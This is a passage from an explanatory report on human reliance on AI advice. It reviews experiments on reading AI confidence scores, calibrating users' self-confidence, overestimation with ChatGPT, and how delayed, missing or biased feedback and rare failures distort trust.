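The term b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence. The term w is the user's sensitivity to the score. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value, one with w = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative w reads it backwards. After each trial, the user updates both:

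new b = b + α_b × (outcome − v)

new w = w + α_w × (outcome − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The average participant began with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.69, so she read a score of 90% as 89% and a score of 50% as 65%. Suppose the AI claims 90% confidence and is wrong. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for errors in the overconfident version (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She now reads 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%, so one confident error has made her more sceptical of the AI in general. Had the AI been wrong with 10% confidence, b would have fallen only to 0.47 and w would have risen a little, because the low score had already led her to think an error was likely.

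Over fifty trials, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident version and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity to the score rose from around 0.5 to almost 3 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident versions. Baseline trust changed more after errors than after successes with the overconfident AI, and more after successes with the underconfident AI. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the outcomes that are most informative about the AI. They estimated the learning rates separately for each version, so this describes how participants learned but doesn't show that they adjusted their learning on purpose. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' individual judgments.

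The reversed version was much harder. In the last twenty trials, 44% of participants were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions. These participants ended with a sensitivity of about zero. They had stopped believing that high confidence meant the AI was right, but had not learned that it meant the AI was wrong. Successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15. After an AI error, their sensitivity adjusted about thirty times faster than unsuccessful learners' did.

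The experiment made learning easier than it would be in most jobs. Feedback was immediate, and all the information was in a single number. The AI was also wrong half the time, so each participant saw about 25 errors in fifty cases. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make two or three. Li and Steyvers add that participants could not form their own judgment, though real users often can, and that the experiment covered only one short session.

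### Recognising a bad score without deciding better

In the dots experiment, participants only had to say whether the AI was right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to make decisions with an AI whose confidence was off by less. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every version, but its average confidence was 60% in the underconfident version, 70% in the calibrated one and 80% in the overconfident one.

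In the first experiment, 126 people worked through ten practice photographs without feedback, answered a questionnaire and then worked through thirty more. In the second, another 126 people did the same, but with three kinds of help during practice. The researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, gave them feedback on each photograph and, at the end of practice, told them the AI's overall accuracy. Neither group got feedback on the last thirty photographs.

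The help raised the share of people who recognised the AI's underconfidence from 29% to 76%, and the share who recognised overconfidence from 26% to 74%. Most of this improvement probably came from the label, because ten practice photographs are far too few to reveal a ten-point gap. An AI that was right 60% of the time overall would get at least seven out of ten right in 38% of such samples.

Their decisions did not improve. The AI's advice raised accuracy by the following amounts over people's own first answers:

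| AI version | Practice without help | Practice with help |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

None of the differences between the columns is significant. The help made people more cautious with the overconfident AI. They took its advice 46% of the time, down from 70%, and the researchers' measure of accepting wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%. But their measure of rejecting right advice rose from 73% to 80%, which cancelled out the benefit.

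With the underconfident AI, people needed to accept more advice, because its scores understated how often it was right. They took its advice 45% of the time with the help and 40% without, which is not a significant difference. Both rates were well below the 57% for the calibrated AI without help. People also said they trusted the AI less, including the accuracy of its answers, although it was just as accurate as the calibrated AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people take an AI's low confidence for a lack of skill, as they would a coworker's.

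The two experiments ran separately with different participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups. The second experiment also combined the label with the feedback, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, participants in the dots experiment raised their baseline trust in an underconfident AI after repeatedly seeing it succeed at low confidence, while many people who were only told that an AI was underconfident seem to have taken this as a criticism.

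Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar gap between belief and action. A model's reported confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in workers' beliefs about its predictions, but for less than 1% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. Like Li and colleagues' participants, the workers had their own guess to weigh against the model's. Users in that position need to know how reliable the AI is and how reliable they are, and feedback on their own answers can teach them the latter.

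Training designers could therefore tell users how to act on a miscalibrated system's confidence score as well as what is wrong with it. "When this system reports 60%, it is right about 70% of the time, so follow it more often than its score suggests" is harder to mistake for a criticism than "this system is unconfident". Li and colleagues did not test this kind of instruction.

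## Does correcting people's view of their own ability improve their use of AI?

When a user and an AI disagree, the user has to compare the chance that the AI is right with the chance that she is. If she misjudges either one, she may choose the wrong answer, so she can use an AI badly even when she knows exactly how accurate it is.

Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes/no questions, an AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. On 30% of questions the AI is right and she is wrong (0.75 × 0.40), and on 15% she is right and the AI is wrong (0.60 × 0.25). The AI is therefore right in two out of three disagreements, and she should switch to its answer. But if she knows the AI's accuracy and believes her own is 85%, the same arithmetic will lead her to expect to be right in about two thirds of disagreements. She will keep her own answers and score 60% instead of 75%.

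She would do the same if she judged herself correctly and thought the AI was right only half the time. Her decisions alone would not show which mistake she had made, though the two call for different lessons. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that researchers have mostly blamed poor reliance on people's trust in AI and neglected their confidence in themselves.

Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the same user thinks that she is right 50% of the time and the AI 55%. She underrates both but follows the AI, which is the best policy. If a tutorial corrected only her view of herself, she would think that she was right 60% of the time and the AI 55%. She would stop following the AI, and her score would fall from 75% to 60%.

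An accurate view of her overall ability is also less useful to the gardener than accurate confidence in each answer. She may be right about nearly every rose but only half the seedlings. If her confidence rises and falls with her accuracy, she can compare it with the app's confidence score for each plant and choose the answer with the higher confidence.

### Measuring self-confidence

Researchers usually measure the match between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a person's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

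ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the gardener names 50 plants without the app. She is 90% sure of 30 of them and gets 21 right (70%). She is 60% sure of the other 20 and gets 13 right (65%). Then

ECE = 30/50 × |70% − 90%| + 20/50 × |65% − 60%| = 12% + 2% = 14%

Her average confidence (78%) is only 10 points above her overall accuracy (68%), because her slight underconfidence about the second group offsets part of her overconfidence about the first.

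A low ECE does not guarantee that her confidence is useful. If she said "68%" about every plant, her ECE would be zero, but her confidence would not help her decide which plants to leave to the app. ECE is also noisy when people make few decisions. A perfectly calibrated person who gave ten answers at 90% and ten at 60% would have an ECE of about 10 points on average, just by chance.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

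People who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, and people who do well tend to underestimate it, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* tested whether these misjudgments affect people's reliance on AI and whether a tutorial can correct them.

In one study, 249 online workers answered logical-reasoning questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. Workers chose an answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They did this for six questions, then four, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six, and after each of those two sets, workers estimated how many of their final answers were right.

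For half of the workers, the four middle questions served as a tutorial. After each question they saw the right answer, and anyone who had answered wrongly also read an explanation of the mistake. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand because they expected people to doubt a correction that came without reasons. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback.

In the first set, the 101 workers who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for workers who estimated their scores accurately. The overraters got 45% of the questions right, while the accurate estimators got 61%. The researchers conclude that people who overrate themselves under-rely on AI. But under-reliance could also lead to overrating. The AI was more accurate than most workers, so workers who rejected its advice for any reason, such as distrust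 of computers, tended to score lower, which made them more likely to count as overraters.

The table shows how the taught workers did before and after the tutorial. It leaves out workers whose first estimate was accurate. Their results did not change significantly.

| Measure | 37 underraters, before | 37 underraters, after | 50 overraters, before | 50 overraters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
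| Accuracy when they first disagreed with the AI | 68% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| RSR (kept own right answer) | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

All four declines among the underraters were significant. None of the overraters' gains met the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0125), though the gain in accuracy after disagreement came close (p = 0.013). Workers also estimated their own scores more accurately. Among underraters and overraters together, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six.

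The researchers suggest that the tutorial taught overraters some humility but either gave underraters an inflated view of themselves or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, a worse record than in the rest of the experiment. But if underraters had lost faith in the AI, they should have switched to its answers less often, and they switched in 47% of disagreements before the tutorial and 48% after. The stated trust of workers who took the tutorial did not change either.

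Chance could explain much of the pattern. Suppose every worker has a 60% chance of getting each question right and always estimates their own score as four out of six. The researchers would class workers who happened to score five or six, averaging 87%, as underraters, and those who happened to score three or fewer, averaging 42%, as overraters. On the next six questions both groups would average 60%. The underraters would seem to have got much worse and the overraters much better, although nobody had learned anything. The average error in the two groups' estimates would also shrink, from 1.4 questions to 1.0.

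Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of adult skills in Canada, avoids using the gap between self-rating and score for this reason. Workers differ in skill, so chance need not explain all of the change in the tutorial experiment, but both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%, as they would by chance. The same problem affects another finding from the experiment, that improved self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overraters' gain in accuracy. The researchers calculated self-assessment by subtracting each worker's score from her estimate, so a higher score changes both self-assessment and accuracy.

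The workers who answered the middle questions without feedback could have helped separate the tutorial's effect from chance, because chance would have affected their underraters and overraters too. But the researchers compared taught and untaught workers only as whole groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. They attribute this to gains and losses cancelling out, but a tutorial with no effect would give the same result. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the tutorial helped overraters or harmed underraters. Harm to underraters is still plausible, because their low opinion of their own ability may keep them following a better adviser.

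### Three ways to calibrate self-confidence

Ma and colleagues focused on users' confidence in individual answers instead of overall scores. They reasoned that when a user disagrees with an AI, she will tend to reject correct advice if she is wrong but confident, and to accept wrong advice if she is right but unsure.

Their first study, with 94 participants, looked for this connection without trying to change anyone's confidence. Participants did 20 cases of the income-prediction task that Zhang and colleagues used. They stated their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. Participants with a higher ECE tended to have higher over-reliance (ρ = 0.34) and under-reliance (ρ = 0.40), where ρ is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

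Part of this link probably reflects differences in skill. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the advice was wrong, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, and as under-reliance if the advice was right. A person who is bad at the task will score high on both, and if she doesn't realise how bad she is, her ECE will be high too.

The second study compared three ways of improving calibration. It used no AI, so that AI advice could not affect people's confidence. The 241 participants made ten practice predictions and then twenty more. The table compares each method with a control group that had no help.

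| Method | What participants did | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining one is wrong | Before stating confidence, named details that pointed to the other answer and the likeliest reason for a mistake | Better | Better |
| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each prediction | No significant difference | Better |
| Calibration feedback | Beforehand, made 20 extra predictions and learned the right answers and how well their confidence matched them | Better | Better |

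Participants who had to imagine being wrong found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend the method for decisions with high stakes and no time pressure. Like betting, it is used while the person is deciding, so both are aids in the sense used earlier. Only the feedback came before the main task and then stopped, so it was the only one of the three methods that could show whether people had learned something.

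Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets were too small to motivate people, and a ten-coin bet was worth only five cents. The payoffs also gave participants no reason to bet more when they were strongly confident than when they were weakly confident. Someone who is 60% sure gains two coins on average from a ten-coin bet and less from any smaller one, so she should bet the full ten, just as she should when she is 90% sure.

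The feedback showed participants the right answer after each practice prediction and labelled their confidence as matched, too high or too low. At the end, participants saw a summary, such as a statement that they tended to be overconfident, and a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. People who had no help rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the feedback group rated theirs, although it was actually less appropriate. The users who most need this training may therefore not ask for it.

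### What calibrated users do with an AI

Ma and colleagues' third study added an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session first and 60 only tried some demonstration cases. Trained participants had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), and when they disagreed with the AI, they sided more often with whichever was more confident. They also had lower under-reliance and higher final accuracy than the other group, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower.

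The feedback session also gave participants 20 practice cases with the right answers, which the other group did not get. Trained participants were more accurate even before they saw the AI's advice. Their unaided accuracy was 78%, higher than the AI's, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Better first answers would reduce under-reliance as Ma and colleagues measured it, even if people treated the AI's advice the same way.

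The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on the cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, a measure that depends less on unaided skill. Practice may therefore explain most of the improvement. To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers would need a third group that practised on the same 20 cases and saw the right answers but received no feedback on its confidence.

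Participants trained with calibration feedback made fewer errors than untrained ones when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but more when it did not. Ma and colleagues count an answer as mismatched if the AI is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. They chose 20 cases so that the AI was right on nine of the ten high-confidence ones and six of the ten low-confidence ones. That makes seven mismatched answers, six of which were right answers with low confidence. Users who go with whichever is more confident, themselves or the AI, will often reject these.

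Even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes confident when wrong or unsure when right. Siding with whichever is more confident, the user or the AI, is still a sensible rule because it helps in more cases than it hurts. If the AI's confidence scores are badly calibrated, the rule could do more harm than good, and Ma and colleagues advise developers to check the scores before training users' self-confidence. Users could also learn to correct the scores themselves, as Li and Steyvers' participants did.

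### Learning caution from an AI's confidence scores

Feedback on a person's own calibration is slow to produce because estimating how far their confidence is off often takes 100 or more judgments. Ma and colleagues based their feedback on 20 predictions in five bins, about four per bin, so chance must have produced some of the gaps that participants saw. An AI's confidence scores are available for every case with almost no extra effort. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people could improve their own calibration by looking at these scores.

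The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgments and learned the right answer after each. They then made another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and a final set without the AI or any feedback. Their chance of winning $4 at the end depended on how accurate their stated probabilities were.

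All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was right 94% of the time, but each of the three groups saw them in a different form. One group saw the AI's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected scores, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the pictures. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overly cautious scores became better calibrated. Its ECE fell by 4.6 points, significantly more than in the group that saw labels alone. Participants were very overconfident at first. Nearly half of their first judgments were below 10% or above 90%, although they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when a typical member of the group that saw cautious scores said "90%", the cell was a blast about 68% of the time at the start and about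 77% of the time by the end.

The corrected scores suited the AI, because a system that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain about most cells. A novice who is right 70% of the time should be less certain, and the cautious scores happened to be closer to the certainty that novices' performance justified.

Participants learned to be less sure in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt. All three groups became about three points more accurate, and the cautious group's judgments did not become significantly better than the others' at separating blasts from other cells. This is the weakness of ECE described earlier, since a person can lower it by being less confident in every answer. A user who has learned this would probably defer more often to an accurate AI, but she would be no better at choosing when to defer. The researchers did not test that, because participants never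 made decisions with the AI's help. They also tested everyone in a single session, so the new caution may not last.

The benefit depended on participants already being overconfident. The same cautious scores might make an underconfident expert doubt herself even more. The researchers also cite a 2025 experiment in which people's confidence moved towards the average confidence of the AI they worked with. Most of these people were overconfident at the start, and their calibration got worse. An AI's scores can therefore raise or lower a user's self-confidence while she is using them to decide something else.

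The confidence scores that best help people learn may be the wrong ones to show when people use the AI. The researchers cite other work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI when its scores were more extreme, because they trusted it more. They say developers should keep the system's real confidence available and disclose any changes they make to the scores for teaching.

### Judging one's own work with a chatbot

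With a chatbot, it is harder for users to tell how much of the result is their own work. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT-4o, and required them to send it at least one message about each problem. On average, participants got 13.0 problems right but believed they had got 16.5 right. A large group who had solved the same problems without help in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

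Most of that overestimate seems to come from a mistaken view of the chatbot. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, about two more than the earlier group did. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, four more than the 13.7 it averaged over 100 runs. If their view of ChatGPT is the main cause, telling these users how often it gets such problems wrong would correct their view of their own results more than a lesson on their own reasoning would. Fernandes and colleagues did not test either approach.

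Participants also had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 in right answers and 77 in wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right answer had the higher confidence rating only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the earlier study without AI, the weakest participants overestimated themselves, as Dunning and Kruger described. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found no such link between skill and self-assessment among people using ChatGPT, because nearly everyone overestimated their score. A second study, with 452 people, paid participants for accurate estimates of their own scores and included a group without AI. It found the same pattern, so a lack of incentive does not explain the overestimates.

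Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was weak (0.21), and the questionnaire's two other scales, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, showed no significant link. All three scales are self-ratings, so the correlation may only mean that people who think highly of their knowledge also think highly of their scores. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is stronger than this evidence supports.

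Most participants sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, often a copy of the question, and accepted the reply. Welsch thinks this gave them few clues about how well they were doing and a longer exchange might give them more. His colleague Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that chatbots could ask users to explain their reasoning. This resembles Ma and colleagues' exercise, in which people imagined they were wrong. That exercise improved calibration but made the work more demanding. These studies have not yet tested either suggestion with chatbot users.

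## When does everyday experience fail to teach correct trust?

Participants in the dots experiment learned to read an AI's confidence scores because they found out after every trial whether the AI was right. People who use AI at home or at work seldom get such feedback, and what they do get can mislead them. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the decision researcher Robin Hogarth calls the first situation a kind learning environment, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and people can tell which judgment it applies to. He calls an environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), he adds that people in wicked environments can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

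His main example, which Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid fever early. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them. His predictions kept coming true, so he could not have learned from experience that his method was worthless.

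Weather forecasting is a "kind" learning environment. A meteorologist who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether she was right. Her forecast doesn't affect the rain, and she finds out about the dry days as well as the wet ones. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth contrasting the meteorologist with an emergency room physician, who also knows a lot but whose feedback is missing or biased.

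Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next, and people must have enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them. Nurses and firefighters often have both, but stock pickers don't, because publicly available information is a poor guide to how a particular share will do.

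Skill can also vary within one job. Weather forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal among professionals, and that people are bad at noticing it in themselves because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one.

To learn when to trust an AI, a person needs a valid cue, something she can see that tends to accompany the AI's errors. Without one, even good feedback is not enough. Workers in a study by Bansal and colleagues saw the result after every object, yet they barely improved when the AI, called Marvin, made errors both inside and outside its error region. Everyday users often lack such feedback as well.

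### How feedback on AI advice goes wrong

Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. They call the environment kind if the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, for example because some outcomes are missing from the learning setting. More experience reduces the effect of noise but may not help with a systematic mismatch, and people tend to assume that the two settings match.

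People never find out the right answer to some questions they ask a chatbot, such as whether they or their sister was to blame for a quarrel. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In their largest experiment, 420 psychology students answered thirty questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got advice on five of them from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Some students discussed each question with the model, and others read a one-line hint.

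On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one, depending on the student's group. Only some students found out the right answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on it the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave in.

| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
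|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. Students followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four about as often as one that had been right every time. With feedback, the record mattered a great deal, but students learned only how much to trust the model in general, and four successes couldn't show them where it would fail. Two thirds of those who had seen it succeed in conversation let it talk them out of a right answer, although students had been 95% sure of these answers on average.

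The experiment may understate how well people can judge advice without feedback. Jones and colleagues arranged the first four questions so that each student had been wrong on two and the model disagreed with the student on two, which made agreement useless as a clue. They also cite studies in which people learned to tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, possibly because some advice was obviously absurd. Even so, students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, so people who never see such evidence have little reason to lower their trust.

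In other cases, people learn whether the AI was right only long after they make a decision. An admissions officer who handles 300 applications a year, using a model to predict which applicants will finish a four-year degree, will have made 1,200 decisions before the first group graduates. By then she may not remember why she overrode the model on a particular applicant. The result will also be hard to interpret, because money, illness and teaching affect who graduates.

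Quick feedback on one task can make delayed feedback on another more harmful. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and become overconfident about their long-term ones, where feedback is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. A financial adviser who sees every day that a chatbot summarises company reports correctly could likewise become overconfident in its ten-year forecasts.

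Feedback may also arrive only for cases that someone acted on. Suppose a dermatologist examines 1,000 skin lesions, 50 of which are melanomas. An AI flags 100 lesions, 40 of them melanomas, and she biopsies only those 100. She learns that 60 of the flags were false alarms. Unless a patient comes back, she doesn't learn that the AI missed the other ten melanomas, a fifth of the total. The AI therefore seems too cautious to her, and she may start ignoring some of its flags.

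Acting on advice can also change the outcome, as it did for the typhoid doctor. In one of Hogarth and colleagues' examples, a company gives the candidates it selects special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance. If an AI had selected those candidates, their success would make the AI look good even if it had picked names at random.

Experience can also mislead when the person who determines the correct answer has already seen the AI's. Suppose an AI mislabels 10 of 100 scans, and a hospital checks its accuracy against the radiologist's reports. If she saw the AI's labels while writing them and accepted three of the ten wrong ones, the AI will seem to have made only seven errors. Unwarned participants in Vicente and Matute's much easier task accepted wrong labels at about that rate. If she accepted all ten, the AI would appear to be perfect. Her trust makes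 the AI's record look better, which gives her more reason to trust it. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its own answer carries a similar risk.

Finally, the model may change after people have received good feedback on it. A translator might learn over a year that her assistant handles medical terms well and legal terms badly, and then the developer might replace the model. For example, OpenAI has deprecated the version of GPT-4.5 that the first students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned about. Even if the model stays the same, the cases can change. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, note that feedback from one dataset becomes unreliable on out-of-distribution cases, because the AI may do much worse on them.

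### Using agreement to judge accuracy

People who can't find out whether an AI is right still form an opinion of it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that people judge the AI against answers they feel sure about. They gave 301 online workers the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used, without any feedback. The first twenty dates were ones a pilot group had felt confident about and mostly agreed on, and the last ten were ones the group had felt unsure about.

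Each worker saw one of three models. All three were right on 14 of the first 20 dates, but they matched the pilot group's usual answer on 8, 14 or all 20 of those dates. On the last ten dates, the three models made identical predictions. Workers who had seen the model with the highest agreement switched to its answer significantly more than those who had seen the one with the lowest (d = 0.49, a moderate difference), and they thought it more accurate and competent. As agreement rose, workers relied more on both the wrong predictions and the right ones.

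The workers preferred the model that could help them least. It always gave the pilot group's usual answer, which was right on 14 of the 20 dates, so anyone who already gave those answers would have gained nothing by following it. Another model agreed with the usual answer on only eight dates. It was right on all six dates that people usually got wrong, but wrong on six that they usually got right. It was the only one of the three that could have corrected every common mistake, although users would have had to work out which of its 12 disagreements to accept.

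Agreement is a reasonable guide under some conditions. If a person is right on a share p of the yes/no questions she feels sure about, an AI is right on a share a of them, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

The table shows how often she would agree with a weak AI and a strong one.

| Her accuracy when she feels sure | AI that is right 60% of the time | AI that is right 95% of the time |
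|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 91% |
| 70% | 54% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a person is nearly always right when she feels sure, the rate at which an AI agrees with her confident answers is close to its true accuracy. If she is right only 70% of the time when she feels sure, the strong AI still agrees with her more often than the weak one, but the gap is 14 points instead of 35, and she will greatly underrate the strong AI. If her confident answers are no better than guesses, she can't learn anything about the AI's accuracy from agreement. Teaching people to calibrate their self-confidence could therefore also help them judge an AI when they get no feedback on it.

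The formula fails if the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose she is right on 70% of the questions she feels sure about, and a third AI learned from people who share her misconceptions. It is also right 70% of the time, but it agrees with her on every question, so she will rate it above the AI that is right 95% of the time. Similarly, a gardener who confidently mistakes poison hemlock for cow parsley would trust an app that made the same mistake and lose trust in one that kept warning her.

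Telling people a model's overall accuracy was enough to change how they judged it. In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin disclosed after the first twenty dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, workers' reliance depended mainly on that figure, and their level of agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. This removes the bias towards AIs that share the user's mistakes. But workers are still relying on a general impression, and Lu and Yin point out that they may then ignore useful information in the pattern of agreement and disagreement.

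### Rare failures

People learn slowly from even perfect feedback when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, about 36% of users (0.98⁵⁰) would see no errors in their first 50 answers, even if they checked every one.

A run of n right answers also leaves a wide range of error rates possible. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is higher, so this value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

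| Right answers in a row | Chance of this run if the AI is wrong 2% of the time | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The updating rule from the discussion of outcome feedback would make the gardener much surer than she should be. With the same starting estimate (70%) and learning rate (0.2), her estimate would reach 99.7% after twenty right answers in a row. But an app that gets one plant in ten wrong would still get twenty in a row right about one time in eight.

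Finding an error region takes longer still. Suppose a region holds 5% of cases and the AI fails on 60% of them. Failures in the region then make up 3% of all cases, so a user needs to see 99 random cases to have a 95% chance of encountering one. If the region holds 1% of cases and the failure rate is the same, she needs 498.

One failure won't show her what the region is. To have a 95% chance of seeing three failures from the 5% region, she needs 208 cases. If the AI is also wrong on 2% of the cases outside the region, she will see about four unrelated errors in that time, which make the pattern harder to spot. These figures assume that she learns the truth every time. If she learns it for a random one case in ten, she will need about 2,080 cases for the same chance of seeing three failures.

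### Making the setting kinder

An organisation can partly correct this by auditing a random sample of decisions. The checker should not see the AI's answers, or the audit will repeat the AI's mistakes, as the radiologist's reports did. The sample also has to include cases that nobody acted on. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten melanomas the AI missed, the dermatologist's clinic would have to re-examine about 230 of the 900 lesions the AI passed. Few doctors could do that alone, but a clinic could pool the results from all its doctors.

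Workers in Lu and Yin's second experiment acted on the kind of figure an audit produces. To help users decide which advice to accept, an audit would have to report accuracy separately for different kinds of case. This takes a larger sample, because each kind needs enough checked cases of its own.

Organisations can also tell decision-makers the correct answer later, once it is known. A hospital could send each emergency physician a weekly list of their patients' final diagnoses, alongside the AI's suggestions and the physician's own first judgments. Recording the first judgments matters because people may not remember whether they agreed with the AI. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that this should help, though less than immediate feedback would. The AI experiments described so far did not test this directly, because participants learned the correct answer within minutes or not at all.

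Curated practice can supply experience that ordinary work would take months to provide. Hogarth and colleagues describe earlier work by Hogarth and Soyer in which people watched the simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, then judged probabilities in problems that people usually get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate. Practice with an AI can also use chosen cases, as the tutorials described earlier did. In the example above, a user who sees four cases from the error region has a 97% chance of seeing a failure, but would need 99 random cases for a 95% chance.

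Someone has to find the region first, and experienced users may be able to help. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a programme to teach these signs to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely but don't say whether it improved new nurses' judgments. Employers could interview long-time users of an AI system in the same way, provided those users had been able to find out when it was wrong.

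Practice that includes more AI failures than real work does can teach users to trust the AI too little. If the AI fails on half of the practice cases, users may conclude that it fails half the time and reject good advice at work. Designers can reduce this risk by telling users how common such failures are in their real work.

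## Does practice with deliberately wrong AI advice help?

Trainers can deliberately include wrong AI advice in practice instead of waiting for the AI to fail. Trainees can then rehearse the checks that would catch such errors while nothing is at stake.

### Failures in a simulated control room

Researchers studying industrial automation tested this long before chatbots were common. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it sounded an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check all of this by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of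 ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% didn't notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned as much from that first failure as the others had from training.

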